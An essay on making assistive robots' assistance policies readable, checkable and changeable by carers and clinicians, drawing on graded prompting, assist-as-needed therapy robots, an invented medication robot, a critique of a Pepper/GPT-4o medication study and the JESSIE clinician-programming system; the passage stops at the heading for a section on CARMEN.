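# Robot assistance decisions that caregivers and clinicians can read, check and change

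## Why carers need to read and change a robot's decisions about help

An assistive robot helps a person do something that illness, injury or age has made difficult. Socially assistive robots work only through speech, gesture and a screen. Physically assistive robots move objects or touch the person, as when a robot arm brings a spoon to the mouth of someone who cannot lift one. Researchers have built assistive robots for people with dementia or paralysis and for people recovering from a stroke.

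Each of these robots must decide whether to help at this moment, how much, and when to hold back or call somebody. Roboticists use the word policy for the rule, or mathematical function, that the robot uses to choose its next action from what it knows of the situation. An assistance policy maps what the robot perceives (the time, a spoken word, a hand on a bottle) to an assistance level, which is one step on a graded scale of help, such as a reminder or step-by-step guidance. The robot then perceives part of the outcome and chooses again. Engineers write or train the policy, but the nurse or daughter who lives with its results may have no way to see or change it.

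### Graded help, from therapists to machines

The graded scale predates the robots, and care staff and occupational therapists, who help people manage everyday tasks, already use it. Hanniffy and Kelly (2025), in *Using Behavioural Skills Training with Healthcare Staff to Promote Greater Independence*, taught one version to three healthcare assistants at a respite centre for people with dementia. The assistant first gives a spoken prompt. If nothing happens for three seconds, she repeats it with a gesture, then demonstrates the action, and only then uses her hands. Helping someone out of a chair therefore begins with a suggestion rather than a hand under the arm, and steps that the person manages alone get no prompt. Staff hold back in this way because people with dementia lose abilities that the disease has spared when others expect little of them and give them few chances to try, which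 dementia researchers call excess disability. All three assistants learned the procedure well, but Hanniffy and Kelly measured only how many steps the staff prompted correctly, not whether the residents became more independent.

Help can vary in degree even when it is only spoken. *Can you turn on the water?* names the step, while *Try pulling the lever toward you* tells the person how to do it. *Examining the impact of familiarity on faucet usability for older adults* treats these as separate levels of assistance.

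Therapists use more judgement in moving along the scale than a three-second rule allows. In *When minimal assistance is not enough*, Yaddaden, Bier and colleagues (2026) studied videos of 40 older adults, 19 of them with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment. An occupational therapist gave each person $20 and asked them to shop for a meal and cook it for guests. The therapists started with questions and hints. With 13 people, they reached what Yaddaden and colleagues call a transition point, where hints no longer kept the person safe or the task moving, and the therapist switched to answers, instructions or physical help. One participant left butter on a hot pan, and several prompts had no effect, so the therapist pointed at the pan and explained the danger. Another kept crossing roads without looking until the therapist put a hand on her shoulder. Six of the 13 had no diagnosis,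 which suggests that a diagnosis is a poor guide to how much help someone will need when cooking.

The three therapists in *Providing Verbal Assistance When Assessing Individuals Living with a Traumatic Brain Injury* also reduced their help. Once an earlier prompt had worked, they returned to vaguer cues so that the client could take back some control of the task.

Engineers who build robots for movement therapy reached a similar principle from another side. They call it assist-as-needed: give the least help that lets the person complete the task. Its main justification is a phenomenon called slacking. When a robot guides a limb and the movement goes well, the patient's effort falls, slowly and automatically, as Reinkensmeyer (2026), in *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke*, explains from 35 years of building such devices. *Review of control strategies for robotic movement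 training after neurologic injury* recounts an early case. A robot learned from each stroke patient's errors how much force the arm needed, and the patients let it do most of the lifting. The engineers then added a "forgetting" term that made the robot try to reduce its force whenever the error was small. A stripped-down version of the idea looks like this:

next help = *f* × present help + *g* × error

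If *f* is 1, help builds up until the error is gone and then stays there, however little the patient does. If *f* is 0.9, the robot withdraws a tenth of its help at every step and gives it back only when the arm falls behind. Help then settles at *g* × error / (1 − *f*), so a patient who still needs some help will always show some error. This error is the trade-off for keeping the patient working. In the experiment, the patients put in more effort and their error rose only slightly.

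Reinkensmeyer knows of only two clinical trials in which robotic therapy did significantly worse than the comparison therapy. One used an early walking trainer with no active measure to counter slacking, and in the other the robot moved patients' wrists while they stayed passive.

Gangaraju, Inaparthy and colleagues (2025), in *Assist-As-Needed*, applied the principle to medication and memory. Their robot for people with dementia moves from a spoken reminder to pointing to full guidance, and they describe its help as "transparent, configurable, and reviewable". The principle is harder to apply here because a medication robot has only a few coarse facts to work from, some of them wrong, whereas a therapy robot can continuously measure the error of a moving arm.

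### One morning with an invented robot

The robot in this example is invented, and simpler than a real one would be. A woman with early dementia lives alone and takes one tablet at eight o'clock, from a bottle with a sensor in its cap. The robot knows four yes/no facts:

- whether a dose is due
- whether anyone has opened the bottle since the dose fell due
- whether the woman has refused
- whether five minutes have passed since the last prompt (also "yes" if there has been no prompt)

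The robot can give her a reminder, point to the bottle, or guide her step by step. It checks its rules in order and follows the first one that fits.

1. No dose is due: do nothing.
2. The bottle has been open since then: stop prompting.
3. She has refused: stop and tell the carer.
4. Five minutes have passed: raise help by one level.
5. Otherwise: wait.

At the highest level of help, the robot repeats the guidance. It starts again from no help with each new dose. The example below is from one morning.

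| Time | Due? | Opened? | Refused? | Five minutes? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:55 | no | no | no | yes | does nothing |
| 8:00 | yes | no | no | yes | gives a reminder |
| 8:03 | yes | no | no | no | waits |
| 8:05 | yes | no | no | yes | points to the bottle |
| 8:07 | yes | yes | no | no | stops prompting |

Adding a column for the rule that applied would turn this table into a decision log, which records what the robot perceived, which rule it followed and what it did. The morning looks like a success for assist-as-needed, because a reminder was too little, pointing was enough, and the robot then stopped prompting.

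Four yes/no facts can combine in only 16 ways, so a nurse could check the whole policy by hand. In eight of the 16, no dose is due and the robot does nothing. In four it stops because of the open bottle, and in two it reports a refusal. In the remaining two, it raises the level of help in one and waits in the other.

### Two faults a nurse could find

Opening a pill bottle doesn't show that someone swallowed the pill. Suppose that at 8:07 the woman tips the tablet into her hand, the telephone rings, and she leaves the tablet by the sink. The log would be the same as if she had swallowed it. Real electronic bottle caps have this weakness because they record openings as a stand-in for doses. *Technologies for Medication Adherence Monitoring and Technology Assessment Criteria* lists what this misses, including people who take a pill out and never swallow it. When Gangaraju and colleagues tested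 their robot on healthy adults, opening the cap of an emptied bottle marked the task as complete, which is sensible in a laboratory but risky in someone's home.

The order of the rules makes the fault worse. If the woman opens the bottle, looks at the tablet and says that she doesn't want it, the robot acts on the open bottle before it reaches the rule about refusal, so it stops prompting her and alerts nobody. A nurse who reads the list can move the refusal rule up one place, but the robot will then treat someone as refusing even after they change their mind. The robot will also still miss a tablet left by the sink. To detect that, it needs another fact, perhaps a count of the remaining pills by whoever visits in the evening.

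The other fault is more dangerous. On a different day the woman's daughter has filled a weekly pill box, and at 7:50 her mother takes the morning tablet from it. At eight a dose is due and the bottle is closed, so the robot follows its rules exactly as written. It reminds her, points to the bottle at 8:05, and at 8:10 begins to guide her, step by step, towards a second dose. If she says she has already taken the tablet, the robot will stop only if the speech software classes her answer as a refusal. If she has forgotten taking it, she may well take another.

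Something similar happened, harmlessly, in the research behind *Measuring adherence to antiretroviral therapy in northern Tanzania*, where patients on HIV treatment kept their pills in bottles with recording caps. For six patients, the caps showed gaps of between 12 and 71 days. Three of them had left the bottle at home while they travelled, two because they feared thieves. Two others had also collected their medicine late, and the researchers concluded that these two had missed doses. The caps' records looked alike in both cases, so the researchers needed interviews and collection dates to tell them apart.

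A nurse finds this fault by reading the robot's list of facts and noticing that the pill box is missing. Reading the log won't reveal it, because the log has no column for the pill box.

### Transparent, configurable, interpretable, reviewable

People use these four words loosely, and sometimes as if they were one. The invented robot helps to keep them apart.

A robot is transparent if it shows what it is doing, why, and what information it is acting on. A line on its screen would be enough, such as *Pointing to the bottle. Dose due, bottle closed, five minutes since the reminder.* *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), a paper by the working group behind a proposed standard, adds that the information must be honest and meaningful to the person who receives it.

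A policy is configurable if a carer or clinician can change its thresholds, rules or limits without an engineer, for example by raising a threshold from five minutes to ten. A configurable policy is not necessarily understandable, because a dial marked "helpfulness" would make a policy configurable even if nobody in the house could tell what the dial did.

A policy is interpretable if a person can follow its own rules from situation to action. The five rules would meet this definition even if the manufacturer kept them private, but then they would be of no use to the nurse.

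For a policy to be reviewable, a named person must be able to inspect it, test it against cases, find faults and have them corrected. This is the most demanding requirement because it involves people and procedures as well as software. The nurse needs to be able to get the rules, test them on the events of the pill-box morning, and send the result somewhere that will lead to the robot behaving differently next week.

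Being able to read and change a robot's decisions is different from feeling in control. *Control Without Control* (Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues, 2026) describes a feeding robot that holds back the spoon while the user's glasses detect chewing or talking. Seventeen people tried it, two of them with motor impairments, and 11 of the 15 relevant comments described a sense of control, although nobody had given the robot a command. That feeling is worth having during a meal. But one participant found that the system sometimes missed that they were still chewing, and feeling in control does not help anyone trace or correct such a mistake.

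The most important distinction for what follows is between an interpretable policy and a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of a decision produced afterwards. Suppose the invented robot used a neural network instead of its five rules, and a separate program wrote explanations for the daughter. The program might write, *I pointed to the bottle because five minutes had passed*, which is clear and polite but could be false.

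Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such explanations must be wrong in some cases. If an explanation matched the model in every case, it could replace the model. If it matches in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong in the rest, and the reader cannot tell which those are. An explanation can also match the model's results but give the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the American data, so a program that imitates the model's predictions could give a person's race as the reason, though the model never uses it. In the kitchen, the network might really be reacting to the radio, which happens to be on during slow mornings. A daughter who reads about the five minutes and asks for ten would then leave the real cause of the robot's decision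 unchanged.

Rudin describes a similar problem to the pill-box one in American courts, which use a commercial program called COMPAS to estimate the risk of reoffending. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges must take that into account themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. If they could read the model, they would see the omission at once.

This carries over only partly to robots. A medication robot's rules may fit on an index card, but they rely on facts from speech recognition and computer vision, which no nurse can follow from situation to action. A nurse who can read the rule about refusal still can't see how the software decides that a mumble was a no, so she has to rely on testing for that part of the robot.

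### The argument for reviewability

The case for giving this power to carers and clinicians, as well as to engineers, has four premises.

1. Too much help harms people, and so does too little.
2. The right amount depends on facts that change, and carers often know those facts when the robot does not.
3. Somebody is answerable for what the robot does to the person.
4. Nobody can correct a fault without being able to see it.

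If all four hold, the people who know the facts and answer for the results need a policy that they can inspect and correct.

Carers in *The development and preliminary psychometric properties of two positive psychology outcome measures* said that too much support is frustrating for a person with dementia, and that too little may feel like neglect. A health professional in *Designing technology to support greater participation of people living with dementia* described families who bring in the groceries, so the relative stops walking to the shop and loses the exercise and the company. These interviews show that people who know dementia care believe the wrong amount of help does harm, but they don't measure that harm. Stroke research has come closer to measuring it. *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* cites an analysis of clinical data in which patients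 who slacked more recovered less, though this correlation doesn't show which came first.

People's needs change as they age, and Olatunji, Falcon and colleagues (2025) conclude from their review, *Considerations for designing socially assistive robots for older adults*, that a robot's level of support should change too. Carers can supply the current facts. The daughter knows about the pill box, and the nurse knows that the doctor halved the dose on Tuesday. But other evidence casts doubt on whether carers know the right amount of help. In the interviews for *Adequacy of care provision in long‐term home nursing arrangements*, every family carer denied that anyone gives too much care, yet a professional recalled washing a man in bed, after which he stood up and walked to the kitchen. A carer who does too much by hand can also set a robot to do too much. There is therefore a strong case for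 letting carers correct the robot's facts, but a weaker one for letting any single carer set its assistance levels without review.

Answerability is the least disputed premise, whatever particular laws require. If the woman takes two tablets, someone will ask why. The daughter filled the box, the nurse accepted the five-minute setting, and the manufacturer decided that a closed bottle means an untaken dose. With the rules and the log, people can work out who should have done what. Winfield and colleagues make the strong claim that accountability is impossible without adequate transparency. But a manufacturer might misuse reviewability by giving a tired relative five rules to sign and later saying that the relative had approved them. Asking someone to review a policy is fair only if that person can also get it changed.

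The last premise needs a qualification. People can notice a bad outcome without reading any rules, for example when pills are left over at the end of the month. They then know that something went wrong, and can use the five rules to work out where to look. Outcomes can also mislead. In *Optimizing Technology-Based Prompts for Supporting People Living With Dementia*, care partners rated each prompt as useful or not and also completed a seven-step checklist, because a prompt could seem useful overall even if the person skipped a step such as using soap. Experiments are needed to test whether carers who have the rules in front of them actually find the faults.

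### If it works, why read it?

Some medical ethicists have good reasons for rejecting the demand for readable systems. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to steady people's moods for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Surgeons kept performing radical mastectomies because of an intelligible theory, that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that it was false. Experienced clinicians often can't say what their own judgements are based on either. These ethicists would protect patients by testing a system carefully at a specific task and using it only for that task. In their view, choosing a simpler system that performs worse, merely because people can read it, harms some patients.

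In the kitchen example, the objection is that it would be odd to withhold a robot with an unreadable policy just so that a nurse could read five rules, if a trial showed that robot got more people to take the right tablets.

Rudin would say that designers don't usually have to choose between a simple model and an accurate one. When the data consist of a modest number of meaningful facts, simple models often do about as well as complicated ones. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the competing algorithms differed in performance by at most one per cent. The same may be true of a policy that uses four yes/no facts, but it is less likely to be true of a robot that has to interpret faces and half-finished sentences.

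A better reply is that lithium is the same substance in every patient, so what a trial finds out about it can be applied to the next patient. An assistance policy fitted to one woman, with her bottle, her pill box and her five minutes, has no trial behind it. Any policy the manufacturer tested was a different one, and the difference grows each time the nurse changes a rule. Trials justify using aspirin without an explanation of how it works, but the fitted policy has no trials, so it still needs to be explained.

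Defenders of the objection would reply that trials can test a procedure for fitting a treatment to each patient as well as a fixed treatment, as they do when doctors adjust doses by a set protocol. Researchers can also run a trial on one person. Hanniffy and Kelly point out that the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine places randomised single-case designs at its highest level of evidence. A nurse and a researcher could switch the robot between five and ten minutes in randomly chosen weeks and count the tablets left. A trial would answer that kind of question better than anyone could by reading the rules. But it would take months, during which the dementia advances, and it would probably miss the pill box, because the daughter might fill it only once.

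## A medication robot for people with dementia, tested on healthy adults

Gangaraju and colleagues built their medication robot at Worcester Polytechnic Institute (WPI) in Massachusetts. They used Pepper, a wheeled humanoid about as tall as a seven-year-old, with a tablet on its chest. Pepper has a harder job than the invented robot because it has to find the bottle before pointing to it. In their October 2025 paper, they call its help transparent, configurable and reviewable, and they expect its policy to carry over from scripted laboratory tasks to other settings. The 12 people who tried it were healthy adults from the university.

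### From a map to a bottle cap

Each of the robot's three assistance levels is meant for a different problem. The reminder is for someone who only forgets, and speech with gestures is for someone who misplaces things. Someone who loses track of the steps gets full guidance, in which Pepper leads them to the medicine and talks them through taking it.

This pairing comes from occupational therapy and makes sense for matching help to different people. It works less well as a sequence for helping one person, because problems don't always occur in that order. For example, a woman who is already holding the bottle but can't open the cap needs instructions, but a robot that raises its help one level at a time will first point at the bottle.

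In the study, full guidance began when the participant pressed *Start Navigation* on the tablet. Pepper used a floor map of the laboratory to lead them to a search area the engineers had marked in advance. An image-recognition program found the bottle in the camera image, and a depth measurement converted that location into a position in the room. Pepper turned its base and head towards the bottle, pointed briefly, and asked the participant to press *Start Recording* and speak. Speech software transcribed the words, and GPT-4o, a large language model (LLM) from OpenAI, wrote the next piece of guidance.

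| Decision | What settled it in the study |
|---|---|
| When to lead the person to the bottle | a press of *Start Navigation* |
| Where to look | an area marked on the map |
| When to point | detection of the bottle |
| When to listen | a press of *Start Recording* |
| What to say next, and in how much detail | GPT-4o, working from its prompt |
| When to stop | the participant indicating that the cap was open |
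| Which assistance level to use | the experimenters |

A nurse could check most of these rules by reading them. She would probably object to the rule for stopping, because it relies on what the person taking the medicine says, and a person with dementia may be wrong.

GPT-4o's part is harder to check. Engineers steer an LLM with a prompt, a set of instructions in ordinary language, so a nurse could read it and even rewrite it. But the model doesn't execute a prompt line by line, as the invented robot executes its five rules. Suppose the prompt includes an instruction not to insist if the person has already taken the tablet. If the woman says "I had it with my tea" or "my daughter did all that", the nurse can't tell from the instruction alone whether the model will treat the remark as a reason to stop. The five rules had 16 cases to check, but nobody can list everything a person might say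 in a kitchen. The nurse would have to try dozens of such remarks, several times each because the replies can vary, and count how often the robot kept insisting.

### Twelve adults and an empty bottle

Gangaraju and colleagues tested the robot on healthy adults first to find faults before exposing vulnerable people to them. Nine of the 12 participants were in their twenties, six were familiar with dementia caregiving, and eight had used similar technology. In the abstract, the researchers describe a study with "healthy adults and dementia care stakeholders", but they report recruiting only these 12, so the stakeholders were presumably the six familiar with caregiving.

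Each participant searched a cluttered laboratory twice for a pill bottle and opened it. In one condition, they searched on their own, while Pepper offered occasional encouragement and gave spoken hints if they pressed the button and asked. In the other, Pepper gave full guidance. Participants wore an eye tracker, which measured the time from entering the room to first looking steadily at the right bottle. The robot did not use this data, but the researchers plan to have it prompt people based on where they are looking.

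Participants took 91.8 seconds on average to find the bottle by themselves and 29.7 seconds with guidance. A difference that large probably reflects some real benefit, but the design exaggerates it in at least one way, because everyone appears to have done the unguided search first. The researchers write that participants "then repeated the activity with robot guidance", and they report no variation in the order of the conditions. They randomised the bottle's position, and during a 15-minute break they moved the bottle and the objects around it, which prevented people from remembering the exact spot. But by the second search, people already knew the room and what the bottle looked like, and they had used the tablet. If six people had started with the guided search, comparing the two groups' first attempts would have removed the effect of practice.

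The engineers also made the task easier by telling the robot where to search. This is reasonable if the medicine is always kept on one shelf, but less useful for someone who mislays things and may have left the bottle in a coat pocket. A home may also contain several similar bottles, and leading someone quickly to the wrong one is more harmful than giving no help.

Workload was low in both conditions. The researchers measured it with the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about effort, frustration and similar demands. The averages were 20.24 out of 100 for the unguided search and 13.89 for the guided one, or about 2.8 and 2.3 on the ten-point scale that participants filled in. Gangaraju and colleagues acknowledge that the task was too easy to show much difference. They find it somewhat encouraging that the fullest help did not overwhelm anyone, but such an easy task was unlikely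 to overwhelm healthy people in their twenties.

Participants averaged 3 rounds of conversation with the robot in the unguided condition and 5.5 in the guided one. In the guided condition, the robot asked participants to press the button and talk, so the procedure itself produced at least part of the increase. The researchers interpret the increase as engagement and suggest that people "naturally sought more interaction" when the help was richer, but more talk is not clearly a success for a robot meant to assist only as needed.

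The average usability score was 83.1 out of 100, on nine questions adapted from two standard questionnaires. Gangaraju and colleagues describe the ratings as tightly clustered, and the middle half of the scores spanned only about six points. But the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 70 to 96, which with 12 people implies a standard deviation of about 20. This could happen if nearly everyone scored close to the median of 89 and one person scored far lower. For example, eleven scores of 89 and one of 20 would give almost exactly the published average and interval. Such a person might have strongly disliked the robot or read the answer scale backwards. It would be worth finding out which, because a robot in someone's home may have only one user.

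The written comments were mostly favourable, but participants found the robot slow and the buttons for starting and stopping a recording confusing. The researchers hadn't timed each part of the system, so they couldn't tell what caused the delays. They plan to replace the buttons with voice commands or with a trigger that responds when someone comes near. This would spare a person with dementia a confusing step, but the robot, instead of the person, would decide when the conversation starts, and a carer would need to check that decision too.

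### Testing the levels and testing the choice

The WPI study compared two fixed kinds of help and did not test the policy that is supposed to choose among the levels. The experimenters decided that everyone would get spoken help on request in one search and full guidance in the other, so the robot never had to detect that a reminder had failed or determine that pointing was enough. No condition tested the middle level, speech with gestures alone.

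An invented example shows why the difference matters. Over 100 mornings, a reminder is enough for a woman on 60, she needs pointing on 30, and on 10 she needs full guidance. Three robots could look after her:

- One only ever reminds her, and she takes 60 tablets.
- One always guides her, and she takes all 100, but on 90 mornings she gets more help than she needs.
- One starts with a reminder and raises its help when she gets stuck. She takes all 100, but the robot is impatient, and on 20 of the easy mornings it points before she has had time to get up.

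She takes the same number of tablets with the second robot as with the third. The second would be faster, because on the 10 hard mornings the third tries a reminder and some pointing before it gives her the guidance she needs. The third is better only if unnecessary help harms her, for example by letting her lose abilities that she no longer practises.

None of the measures in the WPI study could detect that drawback. Participants found the bottle faster with full guidance and reported slightly less workload. Those results alone would favor skipping the reminder and giving everyone full guidance every time, which is the opposite of assist-as-needed. Gangaraju and colleagues conclude that "adaptive escalation from minimal to comprehensive assistance" makes people more efficient, although the robot did not escalate its assistance during either search.

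Properly testing the policy requires knowing the least help that would have worked each time. If the robot guides the woman to the bottle and she takes her tablet, nobody learns whether a reminder would have been enough. Occupational therapists could watch recordings and mark when they would have stepped in, and researchers could compare those marks with what the robot did. The therapists would disagree on some recordings, and their disagreement would show how closely a robot could reasonably be expected to match them. Researchers could also run a trial on one person, with the robot using its own policy in some randomly chosen weeks and constant full guidance in the others. They would record how many steps the woman still does alone. If she does no more for herself under the robot's own policy, constant guidance is good enough.

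The comparison could reasonably include a cheaper machine as well, such as a pill dispenser that locks every compartment except the one that is due. Somebody has to fill and program the dispenser, but if it held all the woman's tablets, it would physically prevent a second dose, which well-timed speech can't guarantee.

Much of this would be unreasonable to expect of a first study. Engineers need to know that each level of assistance works, and that people can tolerate it, before they let a robot change levels with someone who is easily confused. Scheutz and colleagues at Tufts University also began with people from a university pool when they evaluated an earlier robot that helped people with Parkinson's disease sort their medicines. That robot also varied its level of assistance. Healthy adults may not need any escalation, so they are poor subjects for testing it. Gangaraju and colleagues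 call their study formative and warn against assuming that its results apply to people with dementia, but their claims about the policy go well beyond this.

### What would test the other claims

The researchers do not report that any caregiver or clinician inspected or changed the robot's policy. The six participants who knew about dementia care searched for the bottle like everyone else. Their answers show that they found the robot easy to use, but not whether they could find a fault in its rules.

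Transparency would be fairly easy to test. An experimenter could stop the robot halfway through a routine, ask the person and their carer what it is doing and why, and compare their answers with what the software had recorded. The tablet in the study had two buttons. For the next version, the researchers plan a display that shows progress and errors, and event logs instead of raw video. A carer would need something like both to follow the robot's decisions, so in October 2025 at least part of its transparency was still only planned.

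To test whether the robot is configurable, researchers could ask a nurse to make ordinary changes without an engineer, such as a longer wait after the reminder, or no pointing for a man who finds it rude. They would then need to check that each change worked and that nothing else changed. Checking for unintended changes matters more when the nurse is changing an LLM's prompt. If a nurse asks for shorter sentences, for example, the robot might also stop mentioning that the tablet should be taken with food.

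To test reviewability, researchers would need to plant faults. They would give carers the rules, the prompt and a log containing, for example, the pill-box mistake, and count how many faults the carers found. A comparison group could watch the robot without seeing any of these documents. The carers would also have to report each fault, and researchers would measure how long it took for the robot's behaviour to change.

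The claim that the policy generalises has the least evidence, since the study used one room and one task. Testing it would require homes that the engineers have never seen and tasks other than opening a bottle. Researchers would also have to record how often an engineer stepped in to keep the robot working, because a policy that needs an engineer's help in every home has not generalised very far.

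### Later work

Gangaraju and colleagues plan a larger study with older adults and people with mild cognitive impairment, in homes or clinics with several rooms, and eventually trials with people who have dementia. They intend to calculate in advance how many participants they need and to time every part of the system. These steps would address the small sample and the unexplained delays, but the main gap would remain if the experimenters again fixed the level of help.

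The laboratory's publication list at WPI includes a 2026 conference version of the medication paper, with "Adaptive" removed from the title. The list gives no participants or results. Other groups have taken related robots to their intended users. In September 2026, the University of New Hampshire announced home testing of a robot whose prompts include reminders to take medicine (UNH, 2026). *An Edge-Host-Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise* (2026) describes a system deployed at several dementia care sites, with a questionnaire that asks carers whether the robot adapted appropriately. That question addresses the robot's policy, although a carer's opinion is weaker evidence than a comparison with therapists' judgements.

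Gangaraju and other colleagues have also built a simulated patient, described in *An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living* (2026). An LLM plays a person with Alzheimer's disease during everyday tasks, and the user chooses the stage of dementia and the care situation. Fourteen people with experience of dementia care rated 112 of its turns over 18 sessions. They found the behaviour moderately to highly plausible overall, and pointed out where it was unrealistic. They could therefore inspect and criticise the simulated patient's behaviour, but not a robot's. A nurse could use such a simulator to run the pill-box morning a hundred times before any real person was at risk. However, the result would depend on how often the simulated woman mentioned that she had already taken her tablet, and plausibility ratings don't show how often a real person would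 mention it.

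## Clinicians who specify the robot's behaviour: JESSIE and CARMEN

In the WPI study, engineers wrote the robot's rules and experimenters chose its level of help. A robotics laboratory at the University of California San Diego had already tried giving clinicians part of that work. *JESSIE* (Kubota, Peterson and colleagues, 2020) describes a system in which a clinician arranges printed cards on a table and software turns them into a program for a robot.

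The robot was for people with mild cognitive impairment (MCI), a stage between ordinary ageing and dementia. They may struggle to manage money or medicines, and each year 10 to 15 per cent of them develop dementia. Neuropsychologists offer them cognitive training, which teaches ways to compensate for a weak memory, such as keeping a calendar. Clinicians have to tailor the training to each person, but few have time to learn programming.

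### From cards to formulas

JESSIE's blue cards stand for activities, such as a greeting, a number game or a mindfulness exercise, and its orange cards for things the robot can sense, such as a touch. The clinician lays out the blue cards in the order she wants. To add a reaction, she puts an orange card anywhere on the table and a blue card below it, where the orange card's arrow points. The reaction then applies throughout the session.

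Software reads a code on each card and translates the layout into linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about what happens over time. LTL starts with facts that are true or false at each step, such as *e* (the person is engaged) and *m* (music is playing). It combines them with "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), and adds operators for time:

- □*m*, "always *m*": music plays at every step from now on
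- ♢*m*, "eventually *m*": music plays at some step, now or later
- ○*m*, "next *m*": music plays at the next step

The operators can be nested, as in the formula □♢*p* from TuLiP's *Specifications*, the manual for a similar program. The formula means that at every step, *p* is true then or at a later step, so *p* keeps recurring however long the robot runs.

Kubota and colleagues give "if the person is not engaged, play music" as an example of a requirement. One way to write it is:

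□(¬*e* → ○*m*)

At every step, if the person is not engaged, music plays at the next step.

### From formulas to a controller

In control synthesis, software searches for a controller that meets given requirements, whereas programmers usually write a program and then test whether it does what they wanted. The controller is the robot's policy, written as a set of states and rules for moving between them. At each step, JESSIE reads the sensors, finds the controller's next state and starts the matching behaviour.

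The search is like looking for a winning strategy in a game. The person may lose interest at any step, and the controller needs a response that keeps to the formulas whatever she does. Suppose that each step lasts a minute and that the robot spends the first minute greeting her. An invented clinician keeps the music rule and adds a one-minute breathing exercise (*b*), which must take place without music:

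□(*b* → ¬*m*)

♢*b*

If the woman is never engaged, the first rule requires music from the second minute onwards. The exercise can never happen, because it needs a minute without music. No controller can satisfy all three formulas for every possible person, so the software will not produce one.

The clinician could remove a card, or an engineer could add the assumption □♢*e*, that the woman will be engaged again and again. A controller is then possible because it has to meet the three requirements only if the assumption holds. The robot waits for a minute in which she is engaged and leads the exercise in the next minute.

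| Minute | What the robot does | Sensor reading | Music in the next minute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | greets her | not engaged | required |
| 2 | plays music | not engaged | required |
| 3 | plays music | engaged | not required |
| 4 | leads the exercise | not engaged | required |
| 5 | plays music | engaged | not required |

JESSIE uses a restricted part of LTL called GR(1), which separates assumptions about the robot's surroundings from requirements on the robot. This restriction makes the search for a controller manageable for a computer. Kubota and colleagues call the resulting controller "correct-by-construction" because it is guaranteed to satisfy the specification if the assumptions hold.

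This guarantee is useful because even a simple session has more possible patterns than any clinician would test. If a session has seven activities and one reaction to touch, and the person may or may not touch the robot during each activity, synthesis covers all 128 patterns.

Kubota and colleagues do not describe what a clinician would see if no robot behaviour could satisfy all her cards. An error message would be of little help unless it told her that the music card clashes with the breathing exercise, and for which people. If an engineer resolves the clash by adding an assumption, she needs to know that too, because the guarantee then covers fewer people. JESSIE's cards show activities and sensors, but the assumptions are in a specification file that she doesn't see.

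### What a correct controller can still get wrong

The formulas themselves may be wrong. In the invented session, none of the three formulas requires the robot to stop the music. A controller that played music all the time, except during the greeting and the exercise, would satisfy them even if the woman was engaged from the start. The clinician presumably wanted the music to stop once the woman was engaged, which requires a fourth formula, □(*e* → ○¬*m*). The software cannot detect that this formula is missing. The clinician may also have read the card as "when she loses interest", while the software treats it as "for as long as she is not interested". Engineers have similar trouble, and Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019), in *PsALM*, describe writing precise specifications for mobile robots as challenging.

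The sensor may also be wrong. In the fourth minute of the example, the robot asks the woman to close her eyes, as JESSIE's real mindfulness exercise does. If a camera measures engagement from her gaze, it will register her closed eyes as a loss of interest, and the robot will start the music just as she has begun to relax. The controller still satisfies the formula, because *e* stands for the sensor's reading rather than her actual engagement. The sensor card that Kubota and colleagues describe in most detail responds to touch, which is much easier to detect than engagement.

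The person may do something that the assumptions rule out. For example, if the woman leaves to answer the telephone during the greeting and doesn't come back, the robot plays music indefinitely with nobody there. The controller still meets its specification, because an "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. The real system, JESSIE, has a similar but less obvious weakness. It needs a signal that one activity has finished before it starts the next, so a man who abandons the number game halfway could leave the session stuck, unless the engineer who wrote the game allowed for that.

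These faults need different repairs. The clinician can correct the first by changing the specification, if the cards let her express what she meant. Fixing the misread eyes requires a better sensor, or at least testing with people who have their eyes closed. For the empty chair, the robot needs a rule for when its assumptions fail, such as stopping after ten minutes and messaging the carer.

### Eight programs by six clinicians

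Kubota and colleagues tested the system with six participants who worked with people with MCI and had little or no programming experience. The researchers describe all six as neuropsychologists, but one was a psychiatry professor and another was a research coordinator. The researchers explained the cards, then asked each participant to design a session for someone they were working with. Participants could ask for help. Afterwards they watched Kuri, a small tabletop robot, run the session.

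The participants made eight programs in an average of 2 minutes 15 seconds, and all eight ran to the end. They rated the system an average of 90.83 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale (SUS), a standard questionnaire. Kubota and colleagues conclude that the clinicians programmed the robot "without errors".

The study gives only limited evidence that clinicians can specify the behaviour they intend. The researchers showed that the programs ran, and asked participants in interviews whether they could express the behaviour they wanted. They did not set a task with a known right answer, or have a second clinician check whether a program matched its designer's intention. The automatic translation from cards to formulas was also unfinished, so a researcher did it by hand and could have resolved an ambiguous layout sensibly without noticing the ambiguity. The team later completed the automatic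 version, but these clinicians had not tested it.

The programs were also simple, with an average of 8.25 cards, of which only 0.88 were sensor cards. Three programs had no sensor card, three had one, and two had two, which is the only distribution that fits the published mean and standard deviation. Synthesis is most valuable when several reactions could interfere with each other, so it could add little to programs with at most two. A fixed sequence of actions would have worked as well for the three programs without any reactions.

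The clinicians' requests indicate which rules they would want to control. In the number game, one wanted the robot to tell people when they had made a mistake so they could get back on track. Another, who runs research assessments, normally gives no feedback because knowing the result could affect the next test. Several imagined a robot that would first observe someone with mild problems, then teach, and later give more support as the impairment progressed. They wanted to manage the changes between these levels of assistance, which would span months or years.

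The clinicians also wanted to set goals with their patients and to let other professionals program the robot. One participant said they were not allowed to prescribe an hour of exercise a day, so a doctor would have to add that part. The cards cannot record who may change whose rules. Clinicians could rearrange JESSIE's 14 activities, but only someone who could program in Python or C++ could change an activity or add one.

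### CARMEN: a week at home

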